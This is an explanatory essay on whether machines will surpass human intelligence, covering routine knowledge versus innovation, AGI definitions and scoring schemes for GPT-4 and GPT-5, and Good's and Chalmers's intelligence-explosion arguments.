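# Will Machine Intelligence Surpass Human Intelligence, and Which Abilities Would Have to Advance First?

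## What is being asked, and how does routine knowledge differ from innovation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating or diagnosing an illness. Ever since the first electronic computers were built, people have asked whether such machines will one day exceed human intelligence as a whole. The question has become narrower since the early 2020s. The best language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks, can answer almost any question that a university would set in an examination. Sceptics reply that the examiner already knew the answer, and they want to see a model produce a result that nobody had, which is harder.

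Routine knowledge consists of established facts and known methods, and the skill of applying them to familiar kinds of problems. Innovation means producing a correct or useful idea, method or question that nobody had before. If innovation is mostly a large amount of routine knowledge put together, then a machine with all the routine knowledge is well on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and perhaps to superintelligence. AGI would match people across the range of cognitive abilities, and superintelligence would greatly exceed them in virtually all. If innovation requires a separate ability, even excellent examination results are poor evidence about that ability.

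### Lovelace and Turing on originality

The doubt that machines can innovate is older than any working computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace, who wrote the most detailed account of the design, said that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. It could follow a mathematical analysis, she thought, but could not anticipate a truth. She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because people who rearranged their formulas to suit the machine would see them in a new light.

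The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions. Some of his answers are stronger than others. He wrote that Lovelace had seen no evidence of originality in the machines of her day, but that this did not prove they lacked it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any later digital machine that turned out to be original. Some critics claimed instead that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by their teachers. Others claimed that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him frequently, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry.

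Turing's point that machines surprise him is a weak reply, and he expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer and reflected no credit on the machine. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Nobody would call those replies discoveries. His argument about consequences is stronger. He wrote that people tend to assume they see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it, and so they see no merit in merely working them out. But every theorem is a consequence of axioms that mathematicians already accept, and whoever first proves it still gets the credit.

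Turing's most relevant reply for present systems comes at the end of the paper, where he suggested that programmers build a "child machine" that could learn, instead of trying to write an adult mind. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what had led up to it, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine. Turing thought it strange to say that such a machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. He did not claim to have proved anything, and he described two of his own analogies for the mind as "recitations tending to produce belief".

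### How a language model is made

Engineers now train machines roughly as Turing proposed, though with far more storage. He guessed that a billion binary digits would be enough to play the imitation game well, and a large language model takes up more than a thousand times as much.

Training begins with text prediction. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty from the probability that the model had given it:

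penalty = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand. The model picks up chemistry because capturing some chemistry improves its predictions of chemistry textbooks.

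Further training turns the predictor into a system that answers questions. Engineers show it examples of good answers and adjust it towards the kind that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each task, a checking program marks them, and the training program makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Turing described a similar reward signal in 1950 and noticed its weakness. A pupil who learns only from rewards receives no more information than the number of rewards, so the teacher needs another channel, which for a language model is the body of text it learned to predict.

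Reinforcement learning allows for originality because the checking program grades only the answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether its method is from a textbook or appears nowhere in the training text. However, most training tasks have answers that someone already knows, and the technique has much less feedback to use in fields where a computer cannot check the answer.

Many companies now run models as agents, which means they run the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a program to run. The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the command and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model writes its next command. This can go on for hours. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent finds out survives only in its notes and files.

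Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that different models and sometimes people can attempt under the same conditions. Its makers typically write hundreds or thousands of questions with agreed answers, keep some of them private, and report the percentage each model gets right. When the best scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress, researchers call the benchmark saturated and write a harder one. Scores can mislead, most simply when the questions and answers have leaked into the training text. Even without leakage, a benchmark with an answer key can contain only questions that somebody has already answered, so a perfect score doesn't demonstrate innovation. Test makers can instead set unsolved problems and check the solutions that models propose. This requires problems whose solutions are hard to find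 but easy to recognise, and mathematics has many more of those than medicine or history.

### Four accounts of the distinction

Scholars in several fields distinguish between using what is known and dealing with what is new, but they put the boundary in different places. Some disputes about machines arise because people switch between these definitions without saying so.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published his version of the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability in 1943, and Brown (2016) reproduces his definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*. Fluid ability is a general power to perceive relations between things, whether new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that a person first built up using fluid ability and that no longer require insight. From the letters between the two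 men, Brown concludes that Cattell adopted the idea from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One of Hebb's patients, a man who had lost his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on non-verbal tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that the man's conversation and high score on the standard intelligence test could easily have persuaded an examiner that his intelligence was intact.

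In healthy people, fluid and crystallised ability tend to go together. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, notes that the two can be highly correlated, and that scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem-solving on the OECD's school tests correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. An examiner who tests what a student has learned therefore also finds out something about how well the student reasons. Language models learn differently, so we can't assume that the correlation holds for them. The theory doesn't justify doing so either, because its fundamental assumption, according to Ghisletta and Lecerf in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, is that human cognitive ability is not a single thing.

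Fluid ability still falls short of innovation. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle in an intelligence test has reasoned about something new to him, but the examiner already had the answer. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a definition of intelligence on this kind of adaptation. Hebb held that it may take intellectual power to produce a superior response at first, and much less to go on producing it. Teenagers now do calculus for homework, for example, but inventing it took Newton and Leibniz. Routine knowledge is largely made of old innovations, so a machine that has mastered it has not thereby shown that it could have produced those innovations.

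*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), an economics paper, calls a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to code them. Routine work in this sense includes much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators do. Autor, Levy and Murnane used the distinction to explain changes in American jobs between 1960 and 1998. They found that labour shifted away from routine tasks from the 1970s onwards, most of all in the industries that were computerising fastest.

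This definition does not depend on novelty. Autor and colleagues count driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine, although an adult who does either discovers nothing new. They group these tasks with solving novel problems and forming persuasive arguments because programmers in 2003 could not write rules for any of them. Systems that learn from examples have since greatly reduced the need for written rules. A machine can therefore take over much of the work that economists call nonroutine, such as writing a competent letter about a familiar point of law, using only routine knowledge.

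The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science from scientific revolutions. In normal science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers solve puzzles that they expect to have solutions, using mostly familiar methods and holding the field's basic theories fixed. In a revolution they revise those theories, usually after accumulating results that the old ones could not accommodate. No rule determines when to revise the theories or which revision to adopt, so reasonable scientists can disagree. The new framework may even fail to explain something that the old one explained.

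Normal science, as Kuhn describes it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, is more than routine work, though his phrase "mop-up work" sometimes leads readers to think otherwise. It does not aim at new kinds of phenomena or new theories. But Kuhn counted Coulomb's law of electrical attraction as normal science, along with Cavendish's measurement of the strength of gravity, which nobody had built an apparatus to determine for a century after Newton's *Principia*. He wrote that scientists working within a settled framework solve problems they could scarcely have imagined without it. So the claim that machines will only ever do normal science is less dismissive than it sounds, because normal science is most of the work that scientists do.

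The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. The requirement of value rules out the number program whose output Turing defied people to predict. Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. A pupil who independently finds a proof that Euclid knew is only P-creative. Innovation, as defined above, requires H-creativity.

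Boden distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which allows ideas that nobody could have had before. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring and opened up a new branch of chemistry. Boden thought that the vast majority of historically new work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. She admitted that there is no sharp boundary between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial change to a rule permits something that the old rule excluded.

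In 2009, Boden already credited computers with historical novelty, citing a program from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip had earned a patent. She considered combinational creativity the hardest kind for a machine, because no system then had the everyday and cultural knowledge that lets a person tell an apt combination from a silly one. Training on huge bodies of text has since removed much of the reason for that judgement. Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, expected AI to have less difficulty generating new ideas than evaluating them, and that forecast has held up better.

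### Three cases

A standard tax return for an employee with one salary and the usual deductions is a clear case of routine knowledge. The authorities have published the rules, the form fixes the order of the steps, and an accountant works through it by habit. Cattell would have called the skill crystallised, and for Autor and colleagues this is a typical routine task. The nearest equivalent in science is computing astronomical tables from known theory, which, according to Kuhn, scientists regard as hack work and leave to technicians. The finished return is useful, and it is new in the literal sense that nobody has ever filed exactly those figures, but it contains no new idea, because anyone with the rules and the payslips would have produced the same document.

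Move 37 in the second game of a Go match in Seoul in March 2016 is harder to classify as routine knowledge or innovation. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played it against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals of the time would hardly have considered playing at that stage, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, the part of the program trained to imitate human experts estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. DeepMind had trained it on a large collection of human games, then improved it by having it play against itself with victory as the reward. During the match, it also searched ahead through possible continuations.

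Was move 37 an innovation? It does not fit Lovelace's formula, because none of AlphaGo's programmers played Go nearly well enough to have ordered it. In Boden's terms the move was exploratory, since the program kept the rules of Go and found a move among possibilities that people had neglected. It could arguably count as transformational if the professionals' rule of thumb about the fifth line is part of the style of play. Boden admits that the boundary between the two is blurred, so no fact will settle the matter. In Cattell's terms AlphaGo's skill was thoroughly crystallised, the product of immense practice in a single field, yet it produced a move that surprised the field. Cattell's distinction concerns the kind of ability used, while Boden's distinction between personal and historical novelty concerns the product, so a machine may rate differently on each.

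The remaining case is Preda Mihăilescu's 2002 proof of Eugène Catalan's 1844 conjecture that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive whole numbers that are both perfect powers (8 is 2 cubed and 9 is 3 squared). Mihăilescu relied on the theory of cyclotomic fields, a branch of algebra that number theorists had been developing since the nineteenth century, largely for other purposes. His proof overturned no existing theory, so by Kuhn's standard it was normal science of a high order. It was also historically new and valuable, and no set of written instructions would have led a clerk to it.

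Few mathematicians would call Mihăilescu's proof unoriginal, although all of its methods were known. People who call a machine's proof unoriginal for that reason, as they often do, would have to say the same of his. A better objection is that some problems stay open only because nobody bothered with them, while others stay open for 158 years because able people tried and failed. Solving either kind is an innovation, but we can infer little about how much ability a solution took from the fact that the problem was unsolved.

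### A scale with five steps

For these cases, it is more useful to arrange intellectual work by how much of the task other people supply than to draw a single line between routine knowledge and innovation, which is too coarse. Other people may supply the method, the question, or the framework in which the question makes sense.

| Step | What the solver does | Example | Who can judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
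| 1. Apply | Uses a known method on a familiar kind of problem | A standard tax return | Anyone who has the rules |
| 2. Adapt | Alters or combines known methods for a problem new to the solver, though others have the answer | An unfamiliar puzzle in an intelligence test | An examiner with an answer key |
| 3. Solve an open problem | Answers a question that nobody had answered | Mihăilescu's proof | Specialists, and sometimes a computer |
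| 4. Pose a new problem | Finds a question worth asking that nobody had asked | Catalan's conjecture | The field, by what the question leads to |
| 5. Replace the framework | Changes the assumptions within which a field states its questions | Kekulé's ring | The field, often after resistance |

Innovation begins at step 3. Ordinary examinations and most benchmarks test steps 1 and 2, where a solver can at most show an idea that is new to him. Move 37 belongs at the lower end of step 3. Although nobody had written down that position as a problem, nobody knew the best reply to it. Step 4, posing new questions, does not require a scientific revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that one function of an exemplary piece of normal science is to suggest new puzzles, and good researchers in settled fields pose new questions all the time. Anybody can generate thousands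 of unanswered questions, so the hard part is posing ones that are worth the effort.

The last column of the table shows why progress on the lower steps may not carry over to the higher ones. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable verdict on each attempt. An answer key provides one at steps 1 and 2, and a proof checker or software tests sometimes can at step 3. The verdict on a new question may take a decade, and the verdict on a new framework may not come within the lifetime of the person who proposed it. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

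The steps are not grades of difficulty. A professional who has published solutions to several small open problems can still fail to solve a hard olympiad problem set for school pupils. Most people also do not climb very far. Boden recalls that the computer scientist Seymour Papert used to warn against the "superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence, which most humans cannot match either. She estimates that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare moments of transformation had opened. Nearly every physicist would fail a test of intelligence that required producing a new physics. Such a test may still be fair for the claim that machines surpass humanity at its best, but absurd for the claim that they surpass an ordinary person.

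## What would it mean for machines to exceed humans overall?

Stockfish, a chess program, beats every living player, but that doesn't show that it exceeds humans overall. Anyone who claims that a machine does has to choose which humans to compare it with, which abilities count, and how to combine the results. People rarely state all three choices, so two people can agree about everything a machine has done and still disagree about whether it has surpassed humans.

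### Which humans?

Whether machines exceed humans overall depends first on which humans they are compared with. The standard may be the typical adult, the expert, the best individual in each field, or humanity working together. These differ greatly in what they can do. For example, a company of several thousand people can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do alone.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The words "virtually all" allow a few exceptions, and "humans" could mean any of the classes above. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the most demanding class, describing a superintelligence as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of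 people. A machine that beat every individual at every task might still fall short of this, because organisations do things that none of their members can do alone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something less than machines exceeding humans overall. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. They propose a scale of levels instead of a single threshold, and apply it both to narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and to general ones.

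| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems that they place here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo |
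| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish |

A general system at level 5 is a superintelligence on this scale. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. If those tasks include the work of the skilled occupations, no human qualifies even as Competent, because even a good tax lawyer who also translates Finnish is worse than the median practitioner at hundreds of other trades.

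Morris and colleagues also show how widely uses of "AGI" differ. They assign level 4 to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Legg's usage fits level 2. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the best language models already were AGIs, they meant systems at level 1. Someone who uses the word in that sense could announce AGI years before someone who follows OpenAI's charter, even if the two agree about what the machines can do.

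### Which abilities?

Legg later tried to define intelligence without listing abilities at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E

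Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person pressing keys. An environment μ is any game, puzzle or situation that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

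The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts for about a thousandth and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They note that intelligence tests already reward this preference. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial exists that produces the same four numbers and then 58.

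The formula gives sensible rankings in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, earns a high reward in one complex environment and little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward in the past would score higher, because it learns something in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

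However, researchers can't use the formula to settle whether a machine exceeds a human. No program can compute K in general, so they can only approximate the score. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition rather than a test, and did not know how a person would score. They thought humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

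The weights are a deeper problem. K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Changing the reference machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a very long description. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. On a reference machine with the rules of chess built in, the game would need only a very short program, so it would get more weight and Deep Blue would rank higher. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped to invent it.

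*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's performance in them barely affects its score. Running a laboratory or a court case surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so the activities people have in mind when they speak of surpassing humans hardly count toward the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence is linked to making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

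The alternative is to list the abilities that humans have and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of statistical work on test scores and Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and the paper grades two OpenAI models on it.

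| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the hidden rule of a card-sorting game | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
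| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

### How should the scores be combined?

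GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall. It earned 29 of a possible 30 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three abilities closest to routine knowledge, but 28 of a possible 70 (40 per cent) in the other seven.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from the seven abilities outside book learning. On-the-spot reasoning accounted for 7 of the 19, and seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all, accounted for another 10.

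Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Other rules allow this less or not at all. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero reduces it to zero. A stricter rule still is to use the lowest score as the overall score, on the ground that a mind is only as capable as its weakest part. Another rule counts the abilities that reach a pass mark, much as Morris and colleagues require a given level on most tasks. The table below applies these rules to GPT-5, and then to an imaginary model that differs only in scoring 3 out of 10 for memory storage. Every row except the last uses a scale from 0 to 100.

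| Rule | GPT-5 | Same model with 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 |
| Abilities with at least 5 points out of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

GPT-5 is therefore more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how the ability scores are combined. A small change in one ability's score barely changes the sum but moves the geometric mean from the bottom of the scale to the middle. The counting rule is just as sensitive to its pass mark. If the pass mark were 4 points, GPT-5 would pass in eight abilities.

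Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for the stricter rules. He says that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory and learning does on lasting storage. In his view, a system without such storage can't be general, however high its average. He computes a range of averages, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does, and then averages the results. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7.

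The argument is good, but the exact figures deserve little trust. Fourati replaces a zero score with a tiny positive number so that it doesn't reduce the whole result to zero, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8. The zero is also unreliable, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe memory storage as "near 0%". Scoring memory storage at a tenth of a point would have raised the geometric mean to about 39.

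Weighting the abilities equally is another choice. GPT-5 would score 68 if the three abilities closest to routine knowledge made up half of the total, and 46 if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights could be reasonable and warn against relying on the total. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

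GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its profile can't be used to judge the best models of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand with the best tests available at the time.

### Comparing machines with measured people

GPT-5 scored 57 on a scale where full marks represent a highly proficient adult who has mastered everything on the list, a standard many people with a college degree would not meet. The score does not mean that GPT-5 had 57 per cent of a person's intelligence or outperformed 57 per cent of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote at Google DeepMind, objects that existing schemes lack robust comparisons with human performance and sets out a plan for making them.

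Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. They treat general knowledge as part of memory rather than as a separate faculty. A model with excellent knowledge and little else would probably look weaker on this list than on that of Hendrycks and colleagues, where knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30 per cent of the total.

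To make the comparison, testers first give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty, preferably tasks that have never been public. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, and no overall score.

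Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they say there are still no good tests for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In their interpretation, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the people sampled on each, and they say it would probably do well in many real settings.

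If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but many people who are above average overall would still fall below the median on at least one. A machine could do the same and still be more capable than most people at most things.

The method used by Burnell and colleagues is much better suited to comparing a system with the typical adult than with the best individuals. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but a representative sample will include few or no leading mathematicians or novelists. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result.

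### Objections to the comparison

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether intelligence is one ability or many. Louis Thurstone counted seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford counted 120, later 150. Charles Spearman, by contrast, observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and attributed this to a general factor, g. Many psychologists now combine the two views in a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below. If intelligence is not a single quantity, it may not make sense to ask whether machines have more of it than humans.

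But we don't always need a single quantity to reach a verdict. A machine that beat its human rivals on every ability would win under any weights and any of the rules above. The difficulty arises when a machine is far ahead in some abilities and far behind in others, as GPT-5 was, because we then have to say which abilities we mean. A general factor for machines would not remove this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many capabilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used in training. Stronger models therefore tend to be stronger across the board, but a single model's abilities can still be uneven. GPT-5, for example, scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability but still scored zero on memory storage.

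The same test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. A question about a historical event tests a person's memory, but if a language model can search the internet, the question tests only its ability to search. Legg and Hutter noted that standard intelligence tests consist mostly of one-off problems and checks of knowledge. Such tests are a poor guide to how well people with little schooling can learn, and a worse guide to how well a language model can learn, because its training text may include the test.

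Testers can reduce this problem by keeping questions private, rewording them and varying their format. They can also use what psychologists call dynamic tests, in which the subject gets feedback after each problem, so the score reflects learning during the test. Human examiners make these tests costly and may introduce bias, but *Universal Intelligence* suggests that a program could replace them when the subject is a machine.

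Deciding what counts as the machine is harder. Many users make up for a model's missing long-term memory by pasting everything relevant into its input, a workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues think creates an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will actually use. They admit that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its tools, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Both approaches are defensible. An account of what goes on inside the model should exclude the tools, but a forecast of what machines will be able to do should include them.

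A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues against comparing machines with individual humans, because human ideas come from shared language, teaching and cooperation across generations, and groups can outperform even their most capable members. On this view, a machine that writes a better essay than one student has not surpassed human intelligence. The article is right to distinguish surpassing an individual from surpassing humanity, and the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. Comparisons with individuals are still useful, for example to an employer choosing between a translator and a program.

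The article goes further and calls the whole comparison a category error, because AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate. Better machines could not fix a category error, yet the article ends by saying that the claim is hype "until" machines can take part in collective thought. Machines also need not work in isolation. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient programs, has been growing about tenfold a year. After another decade at that rate, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for each one that runs today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress how uncertain the extrapolation is, and ten billion copies might cooperate badly. But if the comparison is with humanity as a whole,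 it should be made with a population of machines, and testing one model reveals little about how such a population would perform.

Innovation appears on neither list of ten abilities. The closest items in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme are on-the-spot reasoning and the rapid production of ideas, such as uses for a pencil. Both belong to step 2 of the five-step scale, where the result only has to be new to the solver. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out because it requires quality as well as novelty, much as Boden defined it, and judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, especially when the product has entirely new features. Novelty and quality are also arguably just features of intelligent behaviour in general. Burnell and colleagues propose testing some of what creativity draws on, including knowledge, problem solving and switching between ways of thinking. Nobody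 yet knows whether a machine that did well on all of these would also innovate.

The omission matters little when machines are compared with the typical adult, but it matters a great deal when they are compared with experts or with humanity as a whole. A machine, like a person, could reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties without having discovered anything. Those scores alone would not satisfy Bostrom's definition, because scientific research is surely a domain of interest, and there the machine would have to outperform working researchers who have laboratories and colleagues.

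## Is there a reason why machines could not surpass humans?

A proof that machines cannot surpass humans would settle the question without further testing of models. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several such proofs since the 1960s. Over the same period, others have argued that machines will surpass humans unless something prevents it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument that machines will surpass humans. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave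 human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument doesn't show that machines can surpass humans, because his definition assumes that one already has. A machine meets the definition only if it is better than the best engineers at inventing, the ability sceptics say machines lack. In remarks collected on the website organism.earth, Good said that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people had it in imagination. His argument describes what would follow if machines took the lead in imagination too. Even a machine that did so might have to run many cooperating copies of itself to design better machines, because large teams design modern chips and language models.

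### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply the part that Good had assumed. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
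2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban on research. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) inferred from these periods that AI++ will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive. But Chalmers chose them to be conservative, and he thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100.

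Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. In the emulation argument, he claims that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, as every other organ appears to be. He argues that people will eventually be able to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that a system that behaves as intelligently as a person counts as AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a system might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. That measure suits the present question because a machine could find a cure for a disease whether or not it was conscious.

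The premise most open to doubt is that the brain is a machine. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain can reject this premise. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger form. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

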